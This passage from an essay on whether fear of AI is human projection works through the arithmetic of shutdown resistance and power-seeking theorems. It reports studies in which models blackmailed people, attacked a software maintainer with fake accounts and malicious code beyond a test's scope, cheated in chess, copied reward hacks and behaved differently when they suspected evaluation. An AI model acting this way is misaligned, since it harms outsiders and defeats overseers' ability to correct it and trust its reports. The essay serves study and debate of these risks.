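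Preventing shutdown raises the system's chance of finishing its task by 0.27, which is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the chance of success if it stays on (0.3 × 0.9), so it prevents shutdown. We have not given it a fear of death. Shutdown matters in the calculation only because it would leave the task unfinished, whether the task is fetching coffee or curing a disease. Even if the chance of shutdown were only 0.01, preventing it would still add 0.009, and a system with no other goal would do so.

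The example also doesn't specify how the system prevents shutdown. Zador objected to Russell that killing people is a strange way for a robot to make sure it can fetch coffee, and that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. This would do less harm, but the operators would still have lost control of the machine.

Zador made a better objection, that resisting is risky for a machine that isn't all-powerful because people fight back. Suppose the system's attempt to prevent shutdown works with probability *r*, and the operators certainly switch it off if the attempt fails. Resisting is then worth 0.9 × *r*, which exceeds 0.63 only if *r* is above 0.7. This limits the argument to machines capable enough to have a good chance of succeeding, which does little to ease a worry about superintelligence. It also means that we learn little from a weak system's good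 behaviour, since a system that complies only because it would lose looks the same as one that has no reason to resist.

### What breaks the argument

Adding a penalty for interfering with the switch is an easy way to make the system in the example allow shutdown. If the penalty is more than 0.27, prevention scores less than 0.63 and the system leaves the switch alone. LeCun's main answer is to include such terms in a machine's objective. He said in the debate that leaving them out would be like building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid.

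But the penalty has to be large enough for the task. If success counts as 10 instead of 1, preventing shutdown gains the system 2.7, and a penalty of 0.3 no longer outweighs that gain. The penalty must also cover every kind of interference. A system could tamper with the switch, talk the operators out of using it, hide whatever would make them want to use it, or run a copy of itself elsewhere. In the debate, Richard Mallah said there were too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough. LeCun thought people could keep updating the objective as problems appeared, as societies do with laws. That works only while the machine lets them update it, and in the original example the machine would have the same reason to prevent an update as to prevent shutdown.

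LeCun also suggested building a second machine solely to stop the first. He expected the second machine to win if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, was moderating. He thought Russell was worried that the second machine, which would be armed, might also have the wrong objective.

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Using the same numbers, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that completing the task would do harm the system hasn't noticed, so that completion counts as −1, and the operators will use the switch in exactly those cases. Allowing shutdown is still worth 0.63, but preventing it is now worth (0.7 × 0.9) − (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.36. The system does better by leaving the switch alone, because a shutdown gives it information about its task that it didn't have. But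 if it estimates that more than half of its operators' shutdowns would be mistakes, preventing shutdown is worth more again. A superintelligence might well make that estimate, perhaps correctly.

Limited goals also reduce the incentive to resist shutdown. As LeCun pointed out, a robot that has delivered the coffee has no further reason to stay on. Another kind of limited goal accepts any plan with at least a 0.6 chance of success. If allowing shutdown leaves a 0.63 chance, that is good enough, and the system doesn't need to interfere. But preventing shutdown would also be good enough, so the system has no reason to avoid interfering, and this protection is weaker than a penalty.

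Finally, the system might not be a maximiser. A maximiser compares its options and takes the one with the highest expected score, whereas a system that runs on learned habits may never make that comparison. LeCun said in 2019 that AI systems carried out their tasks "with no regards to the objective" that people had used to train them. The escape of agents from OpenAI's test in 2026 suggests that this description no longer fits every system so well. But an agent can plan a single task without maximising anything across its whole existence.

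This last way out also lets critics make a subtler charge of projection. The perfect maximiser is partly a description of a human being, the rational agent of economic theory, who has fixed, consistent preferences and always acts on them. Few people are like that, and perhaps few machines will be. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* similarly argues that instrumental convergence relies on too close a comparison between AI and evolved organisms, whereas "properly designed" systems would have conditional goals under outside control. The worked example requires a maximiser, though not an evolved organism. But calling systems "properly designed" assumes that engineers have already solved the problem Russell is worried about.

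Bengio thought the debate came down to whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction. By that point they were arguing about engineering and how much risk to accept, and nobody's case depended on machines having human motives such as jealousy.

### The power-seeking theorems

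The coffee robot is only one example, with a goal chosen to make a point. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a result about goals in general. They cite the charge of anthropomorphism, including versions by Pinker and by Zador and LeCun, as a reason to seek a formal answer.

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds made of states, actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number for how good that state is for the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. The researchers keep the world fixed, vary the reward function, and look at which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

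In a simple example, an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. It aims only to maximize its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four, so staying on is optimal twice as often. With 999 rooms, being switched off would have the highest reward in only one case in a thousand.

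The proof generalises this to any case where the outcomes one choice can lead to include a copy of those another can lead to. We can turn any reward function that favours the smaller set of outcomes into one that favours the larger set by swapping rewards between outcomes. At least half of all rearrangements of the rewards must therefore favour the larger set or tie. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. If we keep the rules but replace the usual scoring with other reward functions, avoiding the ghosts is still optimal for most of them, because "game over" is one state and staying alive leads to thousands.

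They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over reward functions of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's present state and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. No reward function in the proof has to refer to power or survival. According to Turner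 and colleagues, the tendency comes from symmetries in the environment and not from anthropomorphism.

The mathematics is sound, but the result doesn't directly predict what real machines will do. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, while real systems are rarely optimal and never observe everything. It also counts reward functions as if someone might pick any of them, but engineers choose theirs carefully. In the two-room world, they would only have to choose one of the two arrangements that put shutdown first. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that in practice it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

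Seeking power is also not always the best plan. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work by Turner, describes a small world in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of the goals, or reward functions, an agent could have. The move that leads to less power is optimal for the other two thirds.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind leave a larger gap. Even if power is useful for most goals, a real system might not seek it, or might seek some but not enough to disempower humanity. Almost anyone could use more money, for example, but few people rob banks, partly because they have scruples and partly because it is risky and not worth the trouble. The theorems compare larger and smaller sets of options, and don't show how far a system would go to gain power. Turner and colleagues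 themselves write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

Turner also came to doubt that reward functions describe the goals of real AI systems. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written as TurnTrout, he first criticised Zador and LeCun's logic, since evolution may produce a survival instinct without being the only thing that can. But he agreed that people choose the objective and needn't choose one that rewards seeking power. In a later note on the review, he warned against treating reward as a machine's goal. Reward in training strengthens some habits and weakens others, and what the finished system pursues, if anything, may be something else. The theorems therefore show that power-seeking needs no human motives, but not how likely it is in a trained system.

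### Reassurance can be projection too

Yudkowsky and Soares reject arguments that give machines human motives, even when those arguments support their own conclusion. For instance, they don't accept that AIs will turn on us in revenge for unpaid work, because a machine can be highly intelligent without whatever makes humans vengeful. They also warn against the opposite mistake, mechanomorphism, which includes arguing that a machine can't do something well because it doesn't do it the way a person would.

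Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because chess takes intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match and lost the next one a year later. Deep Blue searched huge numbers of positions for moves that tended to win, and some of them looked inspired, though it had no imagination or love of chess. A human player who lost all passion for the game would probably play badly, but Deep Blue had never used passion. Yudkowsky and Soares see anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism as versions of the same belief, that a mind must work like a human's to work at all.

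The same mistake can make people feel safe. People who assume that a machine would resist shutdown only if it wanted to survive will think a machine without that wish is harmless. Others are reassured because they attribute good human qualities to the machine. In a 2015 piece that Torres quotes, Pinker complained that those who predict disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto AI. He found it telling that they never imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents. If he meant this as a prediction, it has the same fault, because there is no more reason to expect a machine to resemble women than men.

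Chiang similarly finds it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human yet lack what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether covering the planet in strawberries is a good idea. But a machine that did step back would need some standard for what counts as good. If its only standard were the number of strawberries, it could reflect at length and still keep planting.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, argues that intelligence tends to improve goals. He rejects the orthogonality thesis as a practical guide and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead: wisdom and goals can be separated, but it usually takes some effort. He argues that education has made people better at getting what they want and has also changed what they want, helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He treats the Second World War as a rough test, in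 which the more moral side attracted the better scientists. He thinks an AI could possibly master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal of making paper clips, but he doesn't take this for granted.

All of this evidence comes from one species. Education can widen a person's sympathies because the person already has some, along with shame and a wish for other people's respect. A machine without any of these might learn from moral philosophy only what humans approve of. Aaronson anticipates this objection and says that he is using human metaphors. He also admits that his answer is partly emotional. Bullies tormented him at school for being clever, and calls to fear a mind merely because it is alien and brilliant remind him of them. His experience is a decent reason to hear a stranger out, but applying it to a machine treats the machine as a fellow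 victim.

In his conversation with Russell, Pinker offers an argument for kindness that doesn't depend on sympathy. He suggests that reasoning agents move towards impartiality when they have to persuade others and depend on how others treat them, because "I matter and you don't" will convince nobody else. This pressure might well restrain a machine that needed our cooperation, but the argument is much weaker for a superintelligence, which might not need to persuade us of anything.

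None of this proves that a superintelligence would be unkind. Aaronson also observes that it is hard to say what ChatGPT's goal is, and that future systems may have several partial or changeable goals, perhaps including the pursuit of wisdom. But neither intelligence nor education in humans can guarantee that a particular machine would have such goals.

### Five arguments without the human motives

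People usually hear that AI is dangerous through a story or a comparison rather than a formal proof. Only some of these popular versions depend on giving machines human motives.

The comparison with a resentful slave depends most on human motives, because a machine that works for nothing has no grievance to act on unless it can feel resentment. The comparison with gorillas is harder to dismiss. Gorillas' survival now depends on us because we are cleverer, and ours might one day depend on machines. *The Selfish Machine* notes the obvious objection that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas but did not shape AI. This defeats the argument if it assumes that clever species like to dominate. But people have harmed gorillas mostly by hunting them and clearing their forests, without much interest in ruling over them. Torres similarly compares us to ants whose colony is in the way of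 a new suburb. Even if machines have no wish to dominate, the gorilla comparison still shows that the weaker party depends on the stronger one's goals, but it gives no reason to think that a machine's goals would conflict with ours.

Describing AI as a competing species assumes that it has a drive to survive and spread. Selection could produce this drive without engineers building it in, if AI systems copied themselves with variations and competed for computing power. The copies best at spreading would become common even if no one intended it. At present people do most of the selecting, much as they did in Butler's letter about machines, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild.

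The scenario in which a superintelligence misreads an instruction doesn't depend on human motives. Its weakness is mechanomorphism, or treating the AI too much like a simple machine, because a superintelligence that can't tell what people mean by "make paper clips" isn't very intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this picture of AI to a runaway lawnmower and reject it. If the system instead understands the instruction but pursues something else, the scenario becomes that of the indifferent optimiser.

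| Popular argument | Motive or trait it assumes | What is left without human motives |
|---|---|---|
| Resentful slave: AI will take revenge for its servitude | Resentment, pride, a wish for freedom | Nothing, unless there is separate evidence that the machine has such motives |
| Gorillas and humans: the cleverer species ends up in charge | A wish to dominate, in the usual telling | The weaker party depends on the stronger one's goals; why those goals would conflict needs another argument |
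| Competing species: AI will fight us for room and resources | An evolved drive to survive and spread | The danger remains if AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete; otherwise very little |
| Misread instruction: AI will take an order too literally | No human motive, but a machine too simple to understand what people mean | A danger from weak systems, and an unlikely mistake for a superintelligence |
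| Indifferent optimiser: AI will harm us on the way to some other goal | No human motive, but a capable system that pursues its goal persistently | All of it, provided that the goal leaves out something people need and nothing makes interference too costly |

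## Are today's AI systems human-like in ways that matter to the risk?

When Pinker, Russell and LeCun argued about whether a machine would seek power, they had in mind a machine that engineers build from scratch and give an objective. Developers instead train today's leading AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody spells out everything the finished system will aim at. Zador and LeCun were right that a machine has no evolutionary history to give it an urge to dominate, but the people who wrote its training text do have such a history. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises much of the research on AI deception but accepts that the training text is full of human schemes for deceiving people and gaining power, and that a model could copy these as it copies other kinds of planning. So people who expect a machine to behave like a human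 rival may be partly right about today's systems, even if they are wrong about machines in general.

### How a language model is made

In the first stage, called pre-training, developers give a neural network the beginning of a document and train it to predict what comes next. This takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. It has to do the same for politicians, people arguing on web forums, and science fiction robots.

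The result can already work as a crude chatbot. Developers present the text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the network predicts the Assistant's lines. In the next stage, post-training, they adjust the network to make replies they like more likely and replies they dislike less likely. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming problems. The system attempts a problem, an automated test grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass.

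Human-like behaviour can enter at each stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, and post-training makes some of them more likely to appear. Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards whatever works, which may be what a conscientious person would do, what a cheat would do, or something no person has ever done.

Some of this likeness is only on the surface. When asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. The models have no bodies, so they must have picked up these phrases from people. Marks and colleagues' example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to dismiss. While playing Pokémon, the model sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and it seemed to reason and decide less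 well when it did. The example doesn't show that Gemini felt anything. Even without feeling, a human-like state can matter to the risk if it changes what the system does.

### A character or a mask?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that the network is like an author and the Assistant is like a character in its story. In their view, which they call the persona selection model, the network learns to write characters in pre-training, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. They say it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to fictional characters.

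The account explains some experimental results that are otherwise hard to explain. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the code mentioned harming people. According to Marks and colleagues, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have written it, and someone who quietly puts security flaws in other people's programs probably has bad intentions.

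A made-up calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the network treats the Assistant as 95% likely to be honest and 5% likely to be malicious. An honest character would hide a flaw in someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of a hidden flaw, the probability that the Assistant is malicious becomes:

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

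If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class, both characters would have supplied it about equally often, and the probability would have stayed near 5%. The experimental results were much as this calculation predicts, although training doesn't literally perform it. When researchers rewrote the prompts so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious.

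Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the networks that appear when a model reads about people being sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic. If they artificially add one of these patterns while the Assistant is replying, the Assistant shows the same trait. The network therefore seems to produce the Assistant partly with the same patterns it uses for its other characters.

Others think a language model's human manner hides something alien. They often draw the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. In their view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to further those aims. Marks and colleagues contrast this with a view of the network as an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulated person and has no plans for it. They are unsure how completely their own account explains what models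 do, and whether there are sources of agency outside the character.

The difference matters a good deal for safety. If the Assistant is all there is, developers can make a system safer by giving it a better character, but if there is a shoggoth, years of good behavior would be little evidence of what it will do once behaving well stops being useful to it. Ordinary conversation can't settle this, because a shoggoth playing the Assistant well would sound the same as the Assistant alone. The patterns inside the network that the Assistant shares with characters in novels fit the persona account better, since an alien agent had no obvious need to build the Assistant from the same parts. But they don't rule out something else in the network as well.

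### Three explanations for bad behaviour

When an AI system cheats, lies or breaks into something, there are at least three explanations, and they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model is imitating people or fictional AIs | Behaviour familiar from life or fiction, even where it doesn't help with the task; different behaviour when the context suggests a different character |
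| The model is pursuing a goal it learned in training | Behaviour that helps to finish the task or pass the check; persistence after a correction; stopping mainly when something gets in the way |
| The test scenario produced the behaviour | Much less of it when the story is less contrived or offers an acceptable way out; little of it in ordinary use |

The same incident can have more than one explanation. A model might have learned in training to finish tasks regardless of the consequences, and also have learned from human writing how people like that behave.

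### Blackmail and the talking apes

Anthropic's best-known evidence is its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for harmful behaviour by models acting with some independence. In the most famous scenario, a model is given an objective and the role of an assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails revealing that an employee who may get in the way is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

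Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario was built to produce blackmail. According to the study's own supplementary material, the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that models can behave this way, but that we learn little about how often they would do so outside the story. Imitation explains the behavior equally well. Anyone who has read a few thrillers would recognize that the email about the affair sets up blackmail, and the model was first trained to predict what comes next.

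Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many scientists thought she had invented a compound noun. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. The researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, had not ruled out more ordinary explanations, and badly wanted the apes to talk. Summerfield and colleagues think that people who study AI scheming risk making the same mistakes, partly because many of them already believe that advanced AI is dangerous.

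Some of their examples are damaging. In one study of chess, a model called o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is fairly clear cheating. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning about models hiding their abilities, but a model that simply followed instructions would do the same.

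Summerfield and colleagues also propose a test for experiments in which a model is told both to finish some work and to shut itself down. The test gives the model harmless instructions that conflict just as much, such as telling it to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the talk of survival comes from the story around the instructions. This is a good way to find out whether a model has anything like a survival instinct. It is less reassuring about control, because a system that ignores a shutdown command stays on whether it is confused or afraid to die.

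Finally, they compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone. They may well be right that the role shows little about the actor. But unlike an actor with a prop gun, an AI agent that plays a gangster can do real damage if it has access to people's email accounts, whatever the underlying network is like.

Anthropic reports that this has already happened outside a laboratory. In its 2026 follow-up to the blackmail research, which covered models from six developers, the company describes a case in which the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. No researcher had written that scenario, but a single case can't show how common such behaviour is or how far the agent's owner encouraged it.

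### An incident nobody scripted

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Summerfield and his colleagues wrote their criticism, was measuring how well AI models can hack. The models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

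The objection to the blackmail study is much weaker here, because nobody wrote the maintainer into the story to tempt the model. But a hacking exercise isn't ordinary office work either. Mythos 5 had written that the people it was attacking were "personas", so it may only have misunderstood which parts of the exercise were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. They restarted the model at a point just before the attack, using a summary of its earlier work, and replaced the internet with a simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model carry on in some runs, and in others asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone and whether it was allowed.

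After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked anyway. It did so in all 25 runs with the full 16 additions, and in 3 of 25 runs when the summary also had a section telling it not to attack.

So a simple misunderstanding can't explain the behaviour. The result also bears on Pinker's claim that understanding what people intend is part of intelligence. Mythos 5 could work out what its operators would want when they asked, but it still did something else. This is a modest but real example of a system that understands its instructions and doesn't follow them.

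Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same comparison on other models. Six of the seven in their main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. But the result depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all made by Anthropic, showed clear evidence of a gap between their answers and their actions.

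Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument. In 83% of its answers to this question, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools as a sign that he was a decoy, although plenty of real programmers use them. In 17% it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a real stranger. In 12% it took the correct date, 2026, as proof that the world was fake.

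All of these bad arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training favoured reasoning that led to a completed task, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

This pattern fits a learned goal better than imitation, though people also talk themselves into things and a model could have picked up the habit from them. The behaviour served the task and mostly persisted after correction, and the researchers saw no sign of a grudge or a wish for power. They had no access to details of how Anthropic trained the model, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. They also relied heavily on the text that models write while working through a problem, which may not reveal what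 actually causes their behaviour.

They then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason given in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. For most of the others, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. A model that is stopped only by practical obstacles may go further as it gets better at overcoming them.

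Newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they reliably do what people intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could be real, or the newer models could plausibly have behaved well because they recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

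GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. We can't safely assume it would have been more careful with real people, because models also reach this conclusion when it is false. OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use, where the work was real. In some earlier incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model's belief that it was only being tested could therefore explain some real accidents too.

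### Cheating that spreads

People often break rules after seeing others get away with it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether they do the same. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in how the work is marked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task honestly.

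In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the next, agents worked in teams and could read one another's earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

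This looks like human conformity, and Vaid interprets it partly that way. He argues that the accepted cheat shows an agent what the group tolerates. The best evidence comes from experiments that kept the cheat identical and changed the information about it in the record. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

But some of the results look much less social. Agents working alone, with no teammate to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A chat message in which the cheater recommended the cheat made no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated, against 54 without it), although a persuasive colleague would be expected to have some influence. Many agents also copied cheats that had been rejected. After an AI reviewer had turned down nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents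 who then saw one still cheated. Vaid acknowledges another possible explanation, that agents simply get a working method from the record.

A learned habit of finding out what the checker accepts would explain much of this without any wish to fit in. If it is a goal, it is a rather unstable one. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. A warning from an honest teammate also cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted. So the same model can be honest or dishonest depending on what it has just read, as the persona account would predict.

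These experiments meet most of Summerfield and colleagues' demands. Vaid fixed his predictions in advance, compared matched groups, and used a broken test rather than a menacing story. But the experiments are narrow. The first 14 used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so cheating is evidently not inevitable in systems trained on human text.

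### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

If models learn characters from text, they can also learn what an AI is supposed to be like. In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a line about not revealing its secret goal. Claude continued that the goal was "making paperclips". Anthropic probably didn't train it to want paper clips. The model had to supply a secret goal for an AI, and the one it gave comes from Bostrom's scenario and its many retellings.

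That is a single example, and the researchers supplied the secret goal. Other experiments have shown more directly that training a model on descriptions of an AI can make it behave as described. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that described it as writing a certain kind of note in its code only during evaluations. The model then started adding those notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

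Writing in German is harmless, but the same process could teach a model to lie or resist shutdown from descriptions of AIs that do. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a study whose researchers saw evidence, in some of their tests, that earlier papers on AI alignment had influenced their model's behaviour. In the same study, models that learned to cheat in training also began to misbehave in other ways. Adding a single line to the instructions, saying that cheating was acceptable, stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour. The researchers hypothesised that the model had learned from its training text that cheating and wider misbehaviour go together. If so, a model that cheats may go on to misbehave in other ways because people have so often written about AI villains that start by cheating.

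None of these results measures how much worse models behave because of the warnings people have already written, which is the effect people care about most. Berglund and colleagues repeated one simple claim many times, whereas real warnings are scattered through an enormous body of text that also includes stories about friendly robots, software manuals and arguments that the warnings are silly. To measure the influence of real warnings, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of this writing and compare how they behave, both before and after post-training.

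If the influence turns out to be large, the fear of AI helps cause what people are afraid of. The fear could still be justified. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can lead depositors to empty it, and those who believed the rumour were right to worry about their money. People wouldn't have to stop writing about the danger, either. Developers can leave some documents out of the training data, and Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AIs that behave well.

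Stories are also a poor explanation for much of the behaviour in the AISI and Vaid experiments. Machines in science fiction often rebel against their makers but rarely fudge a faulty programming test. When a model cuts corners and then explains why it was allowed to, the more obvious precedent is how people behave at work.

### Why human-like origins don't make a system safe

Machines trained on human writing have probably inherited some of what human decency requires. Mythos 5 could recognise that an attack on a stranger was wrong, which the golem could not have done. Wiener worried that a machine would carry out an order without guessing what its owner had left unsaid, but today's models are quite good at guessing this.

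But the training text also came from fraudsters, bullies and tyrants, and from novelists who invented worse characters. Post-training may suppress these characters without removing them, as the experiments with insecure code suggest. The persona account even gives new support to the comparison with a resentful slave. A network trained on thousands of stories about servitude and revolt could write a resentful character and, if it controls an agent, act like one, without having to feel anything.

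Today's AI systems also lack much of what restrains people. Someone tempted to attack a stranger may be afraid of prison, ashamed to face his family, or just tired by the evening. A model can describe these restraints well without being subject to any of them. Human dishonesty also has limited reach because each person has to be corrupted separately, whereas every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses. Vaid's networks show how quickly one bad example can spread.

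The likeness may not last, either. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate human writing, but reinforcement learning on tasks rewards it only for results. The more of a system's ability comes from that later training, the less reason there is to expect it to reason or behave like a person. A superintelligence trained this way might still sound human after its methods had stopped being human, and people would then be judging it by its way of speaking, which had changed least.

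## How can the psychology of the fear be separated from the size of the risk?

People who judge a machine by its way of speaking may be afraid of it for bad reasons, but it could still be dangerous. Concluding that there is nothing to fear because the reasons are bad would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a belief because of where it came from, when its origin has no bearing on whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, and benzene is a ring even though dreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

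The public argument about AI has plenty of examples of beliefs being judged by their origins. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk in public, quotes a *Washington Post* article that traced the idea of existential risk from AI to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Critics in the same article thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison to religion could be a fair complaint about method if the critics showed what was wrong with the research, but the remark about fringes is only about where the believers live and work. An origin can also make a belief look better than it is, since a warning isn't correct just because it began in a mathematics department.

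### When the cause of a belief matters

The origin of a belief sometimes matters to whether we should trust it. A thermometer that has been stuck at 20 degrees for a year gives us no reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, though it may well be. Someone who makes a debunking argument claims that a belief is like that reading, in that people would hold it whether or not it were true. To check this claim for the fear of AI, we have to compare how likely people would be to fear AI if it were dangerous with how likely they would be to fear it if it were not.

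Suppose that, before considering anyone's feelings, we put the chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic at 5%. Suppose also that people would fear it with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.8 if it were not, since films and uncanny chatbots would frighten them either way. Once we learn that people are afraid, the probability of danger becomes:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 0.056

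The fear has raised the estimate from 5% to 5.6%. Now suppose that instead of the fear we had a technical result, such as a well-designed test in which AI systems disabled their own off switches, and that this result was four times likelier if AI was dangerous than if it was not:

(0.05 × 4) ÷ (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.174

That raises the estimate to 17.4%. All these numbers are invented, and someone who starts from a different prior will get a different estimate. But the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.125 for the fear and 4 for the test.

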